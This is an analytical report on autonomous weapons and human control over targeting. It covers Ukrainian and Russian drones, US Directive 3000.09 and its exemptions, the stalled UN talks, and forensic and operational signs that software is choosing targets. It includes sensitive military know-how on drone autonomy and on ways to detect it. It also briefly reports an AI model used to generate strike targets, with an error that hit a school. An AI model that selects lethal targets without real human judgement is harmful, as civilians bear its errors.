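Fedorov's better argument was that fighting with robots and drones saves Ukrainian soldiers' lives. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine should use them in place of soldiers "wherever possible". He claimed that drones already caused about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. While he was minister, he said, the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology rose from 60% to 90%.

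But armed forces can take soldiers off the front and still have people choose the targets. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and flying drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated all of them remotely. Fedorov's argument supports letting machines choose targets only where remote control fails or Ukraine doesn't have enough operators.

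He also told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides said the technology mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. But the ministry was offering companies from allied countries more than five million annotated battlefield videos to train their AI models. Some show people running or hiding as drones close in. A company could use these videos to train software to find people, whether or not the ministry wants that.

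Some Ukrainian commanders thought Fedorov was out of touch with conditions in the trenches. In April, a unit called Skala lost four vehicles in an armoured assault near Pokrovsk, and one of Fedorov's advisers publicly called such treatment of soldiers a crime. Skala replied that the assault had been necessary to save comrades, and invited the adviser to enlist. MTV Uutiset's *Myllerrys Ukrainan johdossa kiihtyy* reports a more practical objection, that drones work badly in fog and wind. Fedorov had criticised purchases of artillery shells, which the army's commander, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, wanted for the trench fighting in the east.

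These disputes were about how to spend money and use infantry. None of the commanders' reported objections was that software should never choose a target, so they are poor evidence that the army opposed machine selection in principle. Not all commanders objected, and the head of the K-2 brigade, an early user of explosive drones, praised Fedorov as being "on one wavelength with us".

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said of AI weapons in general in October, "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. His forces depend on drones, so his warning is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity with the technology.

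President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July after six months. A lawmaker from the president's party told NPR that the reasons were his clashes with old-school generals and his conscription reforms, while Ukrainian analysts pointed to his potential as a political rival. After protests, Zelensky also fired the top general who had feuded with Fedorov. Fedorov predicted that his departure might slow the shift to drones but would not stop it, and Ukraine still faced jamming and a shortage of soldiers after he left.

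### The American Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November, which DefenseScoop obtained, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, when the command can begin part of its work. The Pentagon also plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

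The command doesn't exist yet. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Senators have proposed a similar command with narrower buying powers. The Army has set goals for fielding autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, by the 2028 financial year.

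The name suggests a larger change in targeting than the published plans support. The approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission doesn't specify who will choose the targets. Many of the systems could be remotely operated or use terminal guidance.

Still, the command could unintentionally change who chooses targets. If the Pentagon buys cheap drones faster than it trains operators, each operator will have more drones to supervise. The memo directs the services to create career fields for robotics, which could help if they train enough people.

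### Forecasts so far

Predictions about autonomous weapons are hard to score because "autonomous" can describe anything from a target lock to a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself. Many of these predictions come from people who make or promote the weapons.

In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that people at the front considered killer robots a long way off. Sixteen months later, the Molniya hit Zaporizhzhia, and Bondar called it the first documented case of its kind. If the forensic evidence holds up, such a weapon appeared sooner than people at the front expected, though they may have been right that it would take much longer to become common.

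Enthusiasts have predicted and sought far wider use of autonomy than Ukraine began with. In 2024, Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025, the Ukrainian news site dev.ua reported Azhnyuk's prediction that most drones would soon have autonomy modules. Fedorov's ministry went further, seeking machine vision on "100%" of front-line drones, according to Resilience Media.

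By June 2026, in an interview reported in dev.ua's *Fedorov*, Fedorov was describing the next step as cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them". At the end of July, he said Ukraine had tested such a drone in Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

Other forecasts are too vague to check. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, said in February that "autonomous and semi-autonomous robotic systems" would fight future wars, according to Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’* (2026), but semi-autonomous drones were already in use in the war in Ukraine. In November, Vadym Kushnikov told Krone that armies would not keep a human in the loop for much longer, but he gave no date.

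| Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Killer robots are a long way off (people at the front, according to Bondar) | Probably too cautious about first use; mass use not shown |
| June 2025 | Most drones will soon have autonomy modules (Azhnyuk) | Not shown; hand-flown drones were still far more common in late 2025 |
| July 2025 | Remote operation first, then autonomy (Fedorov) | Remote operation in use; machine selection apparently still in tests |
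| February 2026 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems will fight future wars (Zaluzhnyi) | Too broad to score |
| June 2026 | Cheap drones that search for and destroy targets are the next step (Fedorov) | Tested, but not mass-produced by the end of July |
| October 2026 | AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Zelensky, according to NPR) | Open until the end of 2027 |
| November 2026 | The human in the loop will not last much longer (Kushnikov) | Open, with no date |

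Zelensky's warning at least has a date, but people could still disagree about whether it came true, because software that ranks targets for a general could be said to "lead" decisions even if a person approved every strike.

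## The rules on human control

No treaty requires armies to keep a human in the loop, though Kushnikov's forecast that they will soon drop the human makes it sound as if one does. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, so whoever uses one must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The protocol doesn't specify how soon before impact they must do this, so both an officer who studies a search area an hour before launch and an operator who looks at the target itself may comply.

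More specific rules have to come from national governments. The American rules are public and fairly detailed, so they are a useful standard for comparing other countries' rules.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this design rule by leaving room for judgement at any step in the process, because the directive doesn't specify one. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must also act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

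The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 edition doesn't require a human in the loop either, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without one. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was therefore wrong to say that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may be roughly true of American practice, although a crew that merely supervises Phalanx is in the loop only in a loose sense.

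The United States kept the wording vague on purpose. In a 2016 statement to the UN, cited by Just Security, it said that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's environment and purpose, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. An operator with 8.5 seconds to stop a missile, for example, can't exercise as much judgement as one watching a parked truck.

The drawback of such a rule is that violations are hard to prove. Suppose a commander sends a drone to the countryside in the earlier example, where about 36% of the trucks it flags are civilian. Many people would call that bad judgement, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

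The rules require controls that let a trained operator see which actions are theirs and which the weapon will take, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. A display that met these requirements might have warned the Patriot officer in the F-18 case that the batteries were in automatic mode.

### The senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

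Officials approve a weapon for a particular use. If the military later changes the algorithms, targets or intended environment so much that the approval no longer covers the weapon, both rounds of review start again. A weapon approved for attacking radars in a desert would need a new review before it could attack trucks near a town.

Many weapons are exempt. The table applies the directive's exceptions to weapons like those in the earlier examples.

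| Weapon | Senior review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a truck an operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous, as long as the military doesn't intend to use an autonomous mode |
| Gun on a crewed warship that fires at missiles unless someone stops it | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Interceptors that protect a staffed base from a mass drone attack unless someone stops them | No | The same exception, even if the interceptors are based elsewhere |
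| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | A separate exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Gun that fires at people approaching a base unless someone stops it | Yes | The exceptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects |
| Drone that searches a square kilometre for any truck | Yes | No operator selects the truck, and the attack is not local defence |

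There is a fourth exception, for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could cover some jammers.

The exceptions for defence make sense where people have little time to react and few civilians are nearby. But they also seem to cover Patriot's automatic mode, in which a battery shot down the F-18, because an aircraft counts as an object even with a pilot inside. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval, and skip only the extra check by senior officials.

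The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A spokesperson told the site in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or such weapons had received waivers. When civil-society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch.

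Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no official statement ruling that out.

### The overdue revision

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the memorandum to 6 June, so the update was due by 4 September. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, citing The Washington Post, reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September. There was still no public sign of one in early December.

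The memorandum contains no instruction to weaken human control. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action ...". A strict reading would rule out a drone that searches for trucks without a communications link, because nobody could monitor or correct it after launch. Under a looser reading, an army could comply by checking what the drone had hit and changing the settings before sending the next one.

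The memorandum also says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". That phrase could easily describe the two rounds of approval by three senior officials. The Pentagon could speed up adoption by widening the exceptions or simplifying the review, without changing the sentence about human judgement.

Klare nevertheless reads the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security issued days earlier, as a sign that the administration is becoming more cautious. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears it is becoming less so. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of targeting decisions makes it easier to kill people and therefore to go to war, and he wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update, was less worried about the revision because he expected the military to insist on reliable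 weapons, but he wanted Congress to pass a law establishing the human role in decisions to use force.

### The Senate's defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer drop the standard by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also make the existing review a legal requirement and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

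The committee added a list of requirements for autonomous weapons. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end the attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data, and records must be kept of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

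NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. This is fair, since the list describes what the equipment must allow rather than how carefully anyone must think. But some of the features would make a practical difference, depending on the interpretation. A drone that hunts trucks beyond radio range would be illegal if it must allow intervention throughout its flight, but legal if it only needs a link that works when nobody is jamming it. The committee probably didn't intend the strictest reading, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

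The bill would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which the administration's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

The prospects of the Senate committee's defence bill are uncertain. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version, and as of mid-November staff were negotiating a compromise. The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. The rules on autonomy could still be revived after that, because they largely follow a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

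### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its product. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court, and in late October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

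Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control lethal autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians, but he said the weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using Claude for weapons without human involvement, but it objected to letting a company decide how the armed forces may operate.

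Even if neither side wanted Claude to run an autonomous weapon, a supplier's ban on that use could be awkward for the Pentagon. Officers might have to ask the company's lawyers whether a planned use counts as "fully autonomous", a term governments don't agree on. And if the company could switch its model off, it might do so in the middle of a war.

Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon's assurance rested on policy, which the Pentagon can change. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" would include them once the officials in the senior review approved them. A contract can't change without the company's consent. This is a reason for Congress to set the limit, as Horowitz suggested, since voters can hold legislators accountable for a law and the Pentagon can't revise it alone.

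The White House took the Pentagon's side in the June memorandum. National security agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. It isn't entirely clear whether a clause that forbids one use from the start counts as "preventing use", as switching the system off does.

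The dispute also didn't cover how the military was reportedly using Claude. According to a Washington Post article summarised by RTVI, American forces used it to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. That is decision support, which Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover. NOTUS writes that such uses came under scrutiny after American forces hit an Iranian girls' school they had labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't report that Claude picked the school. A person confirming the target at the last moment could have made the same mistake from the same data.

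### Other countries' rules

Ukraine's rule is stricter than the American one because it requires a person to confirm the attack at the final stage. In practice, this seems to mean that someone must have chosen or approved the target before the drone starts its attack. It can't mean confirmation at the last moment before impact, because a pilot using NORDA's module may hand over control 80 seconds earlier.

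Kokhanovskyi wants the rule lifted for interceptors. If nobody confirmed the targets in the Crimea tests that Fedorov described, either the rule allows exceptions for tests or someone set it aside. Azhnyuk's case for matching Russia will probably be more persuasive if Russian attacks get faster. But the public discussion so far is about what manufacturers and officials want, and the details of any internal government talks are not known.

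Britain has a flexible standard much like the American one. In a 2022 policy paper, its defence ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise the weapon live or set its limits beforehand. Under that standard, a drone that searches a square kilometre for trucks might be acceptable if a commander had chosen the area and time carefully. Britain also says it does not intend to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, a phrase that can be much narrower than the Pentagon's term "autonomous".

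The French position has a similar gap. In 2021, the ethics committee that advises France's defence ministry recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons outside the military command's control. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which commanders may allow, within set limits, even to identify and attack targets. The Pentagon would classify many of those as autonomous. France differs more clearly from the United States on international law. In November, it was among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for agreeing on binding rules, according to WGCU.

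Less is known about the rules Russia and China apply to their own forces. At earlier UN talks, Russia accepted that people should be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation and switch it off, but it insisted that each state should choose its own form of control. If the Ukrainian investigators are right that the Molniyas had no antennas, nobody could have switched them off in flight. In that case, either Russia does not apply that principle to these drones, or it thinks setting the target classes and the route is enough control.

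China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would affect few real weapons. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a loitering munition that an operator could abort, even if the operator never intervened.

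### What the UN experts removed

In June this year, the UN expert group's draft included a provision that a person must verify targets selected by AI before a strike. The group dropped that provision from the version it adopted on 4 September, along with requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that states take ethical considerations into account.

The Washington Post attributed these changes to American and Russian diplomats. According to RTVI's summary, they got the provisions removed over about 15 hours on the last day of the session, after the UN had turned off its cameras and sent civil-society observers out of the room. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* gives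 a similar account and calls the loss of human verification the greatest concern.

The evidence on who was responsible is fairly good but one-sided. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer its questions, so neither government's reasons are public.

The negotiators probably removed the provision partly because it conflicted with the use of weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits. If a person had to verify every target that software selects, Harpy would break the rule each time it found a radar, and Phalanx would break it each time it fired at a missile without the crew's approval. The negotiators could have added an exception for urgent defence against missiles, which would have covered Phalanx but not Harpy, so Phalanx alone doesn't explain why they removed the whole provision.

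The objection to "reliable" is harder to understand, because the White House had demanded reliable AI for its own forces in June, and reliability is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The United States probably accepts the standard but doesn't want other governments to judge whether the United States has met it. President Trump told the UN later in September that the United States rejected any global scheme for controlling AI.

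Existing law still imposes a duty to verify targets, but removing the provision on verification left no agreed answer on whether software can carry out that duty. A government that wants to let a drone verify targets can now point out that negotiators considered requiring a person to do it and decided against it.

### Two more years of talks

The expert group's text was only a recommendation, and the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with it at their five-yearly review conference in November. They gave the group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, A News reports. The group will keep working on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it is expected to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

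The two-year compromise leaned towards the opponents of a treaty. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, while the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The treaty's supporters got a timeline closer to the one they wanted, but no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from completing its formal review of the convention.

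Supporters of a treaty are in the majority, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. That number overstates support for a treaty, because a state can vote for an "instrument" and later argue that it should be voluntary. At the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

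The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. When talks on landmines stalled under the same convention, a group of countries negotiated the Ottawa treaty outside it. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty made there could be stricter, but the United States and Russia could decline to join.

### Is a treaty worth having without the main users?

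Landmines offer some evidence on this. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. Pressures other than the treaty may also have contributed. The evidence from Europe is less encouraging. The Straits Times reports that several European countries have recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. They left when they thought they might need landmines, and a limit on autonomous drones would also matter most when countries thought they might need those weapons.

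Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, and the argument has some merit. It is very probably already illegal to send a drone to the edge of a town when 74% of the trucks it flags will be civilian, or to send one to attack a civilian gas station with no military use. A government prepared to do either might also ignore a new treaty. Technology also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Senator Rounds told NOTUS that even a national policy might be out of date within six months.

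The weakness of existing law is that it usually depends on what a commander knew and intended in a particular case. A prosecutor would have to find out the software's error rate, whether the commander knew it, and how many civilians the commander expected in the area. A ban on a kind of weapon avoids most of these questions. National rules can too, but the government that wrote them can waive or rewrite them, as the June order to revise Directive 3000.09 showed.

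The ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree international limits on autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Gisel as saying that the organisation wants to prohibit only those that target people and those whose effects the operators can't adequately predict. States would regulate the rest. The ICRC (2026) wrote in August that whether armies would use autonomous weapons was no longer in question, and that the task was to regulate them.

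The first ban depends on what "predict" means. An operator who sends a drone to look for trucks can't predict which one it will hit, so requiring that would ban nearly every autonomous weapon. If the operator only has to predict the overall results, a well-tested drone would pass even at the edge of the town, because the operator could accurately predict that about three in four of its flags would be wrong. Predictability is therefore useful only together with limits on where armies may use the weapon. The word is now gone from the UN text, so supporters of this ban have lost their clearest starting point for negotiations.

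The ban on weapons that target people is simpler to apply, and it would address the problem of surrender. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel also makes the ethical argument that such weapons "reduce human beings to data" and that the machine's calculation then determines who dies. A sceptic could object that a soldier killed by artillery gets no more individual consideration, but this objection is weaker if the software compares several people and picks one, because that person is singled out without any human having considered them.

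The military disadvantage also seems limited for now, since operators could still attack soldiers with drones that need a person to mark the target. But the disadvantage would grow if jamming became heavier, and it would be greatest for an army short of infantry.

The ban would protect fewer people than it might appear to, because it would still allow weapons that target vehicles. A drone that hunts trucks will usually kill the driver. Armies might respond to the ban by choosing vehicles as the target class to kill the people inside. Civilians would still be at risk from the errors in the truck example, so the ICRC also wants limits on the weapons that remain legal.

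Enforcement would also be difficult, because a drone that can recognise people to avoid them has most of what it needs to attack them. Banning the ability to recognise people would therefore make drones more dangerous to bystanders. The ICRC's wording avoids this problem by covering weapons "designed or used" to target people directly, but an inspector would then have to check which classes of object the software treats as targets, and an army could change those with an update the night before an attack.

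## Signs that targeting decisions are passing to machines

An army can change a drone's target classes overnight, so most evidence about who chose a target has to come from what the weapon did and how the army operates. Outsiders can examine wreckage and strikes. Records of operations, orders, purchases and training are better evidence of how often machines select targets, but the army under suspicion holds most of them.

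### Wreckage and strikes

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) considers a recovered drone's inability to receive remote input strong evidence that it operated autonomously. This is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone, but as with the Molniyas, it may only have been following a programmed route. Only people with access to the wreck can check for a control link, and because an explosion can tear off an antenna, they should also check whether the radio is missing.

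A design change in one drone model is more informative than a single wreck. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, used to find a mobile-network modem in Russia's V2U drone. By September 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site Telegraf, he had examined a third V2U without one. Telegraf says an operator could have flown the drone through the modem, although Beskrestnov said only that it was there for some purpose. Its removal suggests that the designers no longer expected anyone to be in contact with the drone, which is consistent with the drone either choosing its own targets or flying a fixed route.

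Beskrestnov also wrote that V2Us had attacked crowds at a market. The quoted post gives no place or date, and operators could have entered the market's fixed position before launch. If software instead picked those people, this case would be worse than any graded earlier.

A working link to an operator, or an antenna in a drone's wreckage, doesn't prove that a person chose the target. An expert quoted by UNN describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where the drone can search by itself if it loses contact.

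A defender's receivers can record a drone's radio signals during its flight, so this evidence survives the explosion. If they detect none, the drone was probably not sending live video by radio, and so was probably not being piloted in the ordinary way. It could still have been controlled through a fibre-optic cable, followed a fixed route, or been able to receive an order to abort without transmitting anything. The receivers may also have missed a signal, especially a narrow beam aimed at a satellite.

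The target classes stored in a drone's memory show what its software can recognise but, as in the Zaporizhzhia case, not whether the drone attacks when it finds a match. A drone could use the same list to highlight trucks for an operator. Investigators can find the list only if the memory is readable, and Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Kallenborn also writes that the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence against autonomy. Harpy shows that this claim is too broad, but it holds up better for drones that rely on cameras. A computer the size of a credit card is enough for visual navigation, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's Ukrainian study *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), and similar hardware can hold a lock on a chosen target. Finding and classifying targets takes a more capable computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson.

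A hit on an object that no one had located before launch is stronger evidence that software chose the target. Suppose a drone takes off 60 km from a truck and flies for 40 minutes at 25 metres a second. If the truck parked ten minutes before the impact, nobody could have entered its position at launch. If the drone also had no link to an operator, software probably found the truck. Otherwise, the attacker either knew trucks would stop there or aimed the drone at something fixed nearby.

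The defender is best placed to notice this, because it knows when the truck arrived. Outsiders would need video with a reliable time stamp. According to Molfar, human operators need satellites or a chain of relays to attack moving targets far behind the front. A long-range hit on a moving vehicle therefore suggests that either the operator had an undetected communications link or a machine chose the target.

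If drones repeatedly hit one class of object under full jamming, the pattern can rule out chance. If fuel tanks make up a tenth of the objects in a district, and eight drones hit eight objects at random, the chance that at least six are tanks is about 1 in 43,000. But drones sent to a list of the tanks' coordinates would produce the same pattern. A defender could test for this by setting up dummy tanks shortly before an attack, since drones flying to coordinates would ignore them. The defender would also have to show that the jamming was complete, and jammers rarely cover every frequency.

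### Weighing two signs together

Suppose investigators recover a drone and, before opening it, think there is a 10% chance that it selects its own targets. They expect 90% of drones that select their own targets to lack a control antenna, compared with 30% of other drones. They also expect to find a list of target classes in 80% of the drones that select their own targets and 5% of the others. All these figures are invented. The table applies them to 1,000 similar drones.

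| | Select their own targets | Don't | Share that select their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drones | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| No antenna | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| No antenna, and a list of target classes | 72 | 13.5 | 84% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The initial odds of machine selection are 1 to 9. The missing antenna is three times as likely with machine selection as without it (90% against 30%), so it multiplies the odds by 3. The class list multiplies them by 16 (80% against 5%), which gives odds of 48 to 9, or about 84%.

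The multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent, meaning that among drones of either kind, those without an antenna are as likely to have a class list as those with one. The signs may well be dependent, because a drone that flies to a fixed site and uses image recognition for the final approach would have no antenna and might carry a class list. If 40% of the 270 other drones without antennas had class lists, there would be 108 such drones instead of 13.5, and the result would drop from 84% to 40%.

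The result also depends on the starting chance. With the original likelihoods, a starting chance of 1% leads to 33%, while 30% leads to 95%. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says there are no reliable counts of drones with AI functions, but that they seem to be a small percentage of the millions in use. The starting chance for a drone picked at random from a field of debris should therefore be well below 10%. It should be higher for a drone that flew silently and hit a newly parked truck, but an investigator who uses the silence to set the starting chance can't count it again later.

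If the investigators read the whole memory and find no class list, the chance drops from 25% to about 7%. If the memory is encrypted, they can't check for a list, so the chance stays at 25%.

The public usually has to rely on what investigators report. If there is a 15% chance that they would report a class list where none exists, the 84% falls to 59%. Independent access to the code would therefore add a lot of evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case, where only the Ukrainian side appears to have read it. Opening a second drone from the same batch would add much less, because it would probably carry the same software, whatever that software does.

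### Figures from operations

In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. The broadcast described software that replans routes under jamming, which is navigation, not choosing targets. If all 200 drones attacked within five minutes, the soldier would have 1.5 seconds for each, which is too little time to choose a target. But if they attacked over a whole day, or flew to 200 known addresses, one person could have chosen every target. The number of weapons per operator is therefore weak evidence that machines are choosing targets unless we also know how much time was available for each attack.

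Outsiders can count drones more easily than they can count operators. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control, and for reactions that seem too fast for a person. Kallenborn also suggests watching whether a large group adapts to events, since drones on programmed routes wouldn't.

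The other operational signs are in the army's own records. The table describes an invented unit that uses software to propose targets.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a week | 100 | 600 |
| Typical time per approval | 90 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Proposals refused | 12% | 2% |
| Attacks without live video in the last minute | 20% | 60% |
| Targets first found by software | 25% | 85% |
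| Attacks that a person approved | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows no change. The changes in the other rows could each have a cause other than machines taking over targeting decisions. Approvals get faster if the targets are easier, such as a column of tanks stuck in a field. Refusals fall if the software improves. Video is lost more often if the enemy jams more heavily, but people are still choosing the targets if operators mark them before the video ends. To tell whether people are still choosing, we need to know how often the video ended before anyone had marked a target.

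A commander can test the innocent explanations by slipping in proposals known to be wrong, as described earlier, or by comparing approval times for easy and difficult cases. If reviewers spend 12 seconds each on a tank in an open field and a truck outside a school, they are probably not assessing either.

The rise in targets first found by software is the easiest change to overlook, because armies buy such software to find targets. In a 2025 study cited by Molfar, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, point out that the operator makes the final decision only after the system has chosen the candidates.

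Sari offers a more detailed way to track the change by dividing the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether such a target is lawful, and identifying the particular object. In March, people in the invented unit might do most of these tasks. By September, software might do all of them except the legal judgement, which a commander made once for all military trucks. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over targeting as a whole. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, so nobody can complete it when the weapon is activated.

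Outsiders will see such figures only through leaks, court cases or parliamentary inquiries, and many units may not collect them. The article on The Cove proposes that Australian units record, after each strike based on AI advice, the model used, its stated confidence, the evidence used to check the target and any doubts about the training data. Combined across units, these records would show most of the trends in the table.

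### Orders, purchases and training

Some weapons, such as the Altius, could already attack without human approval, so the orders for using them may change before the equipment does. Institutional signs, such as a change in orders, are more direct evidence of who chooses the target than anything found in a wreck.

| Sign | What it would show | What else could explain it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
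| Orders let drones attack after losing their link | Commanders accept attacks that nobody can stop | The orders may cover only targets an operator has marked | The units, close allies, enemies who intercept or capture the orders |
| Wider target classes and search areas | Software has more objects to choose from | Civilians may have left, or intelligence may have improved | Commanders and their lawyers; sometimes anyone who maps the strikes |
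| Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon | The government wants the option to use it | The approval may be for missile defence or for tests | Officials, and legislators if they ask |
| An army buys weapons without an abort function | The buyer doesn't expect anyone to intervene after launch | The weapon may be for marked targets only, like a guided shell | Bidders, auditors and readers of public tenders |
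| Courses teach soldiers to set classes and areas instead of marking targets | The army expects ordinary units to work this way | The course may be an experiment | Trainees, instructors and readers of manuals |

When a drone loses its link to the operator, an order that lets it "continue" an attack allows it to guide itself to a target a person has already chosen, while an order that lets it "search" allows it to choose the target itself. An outsider who learns only that drones may attack without a link can't tell which the order allows.

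One standard for judging purchases is the Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon must stop or ask an operator if it can't finish in time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this the "finger on the button" form of human control, which is a little generous, because a timer that ends the search would also satisfy the rule. A tender for a weapon that searches for targets but has neither a timer nor an abort function would therefore be a much clearer warning than one that leaves out only the abort function.

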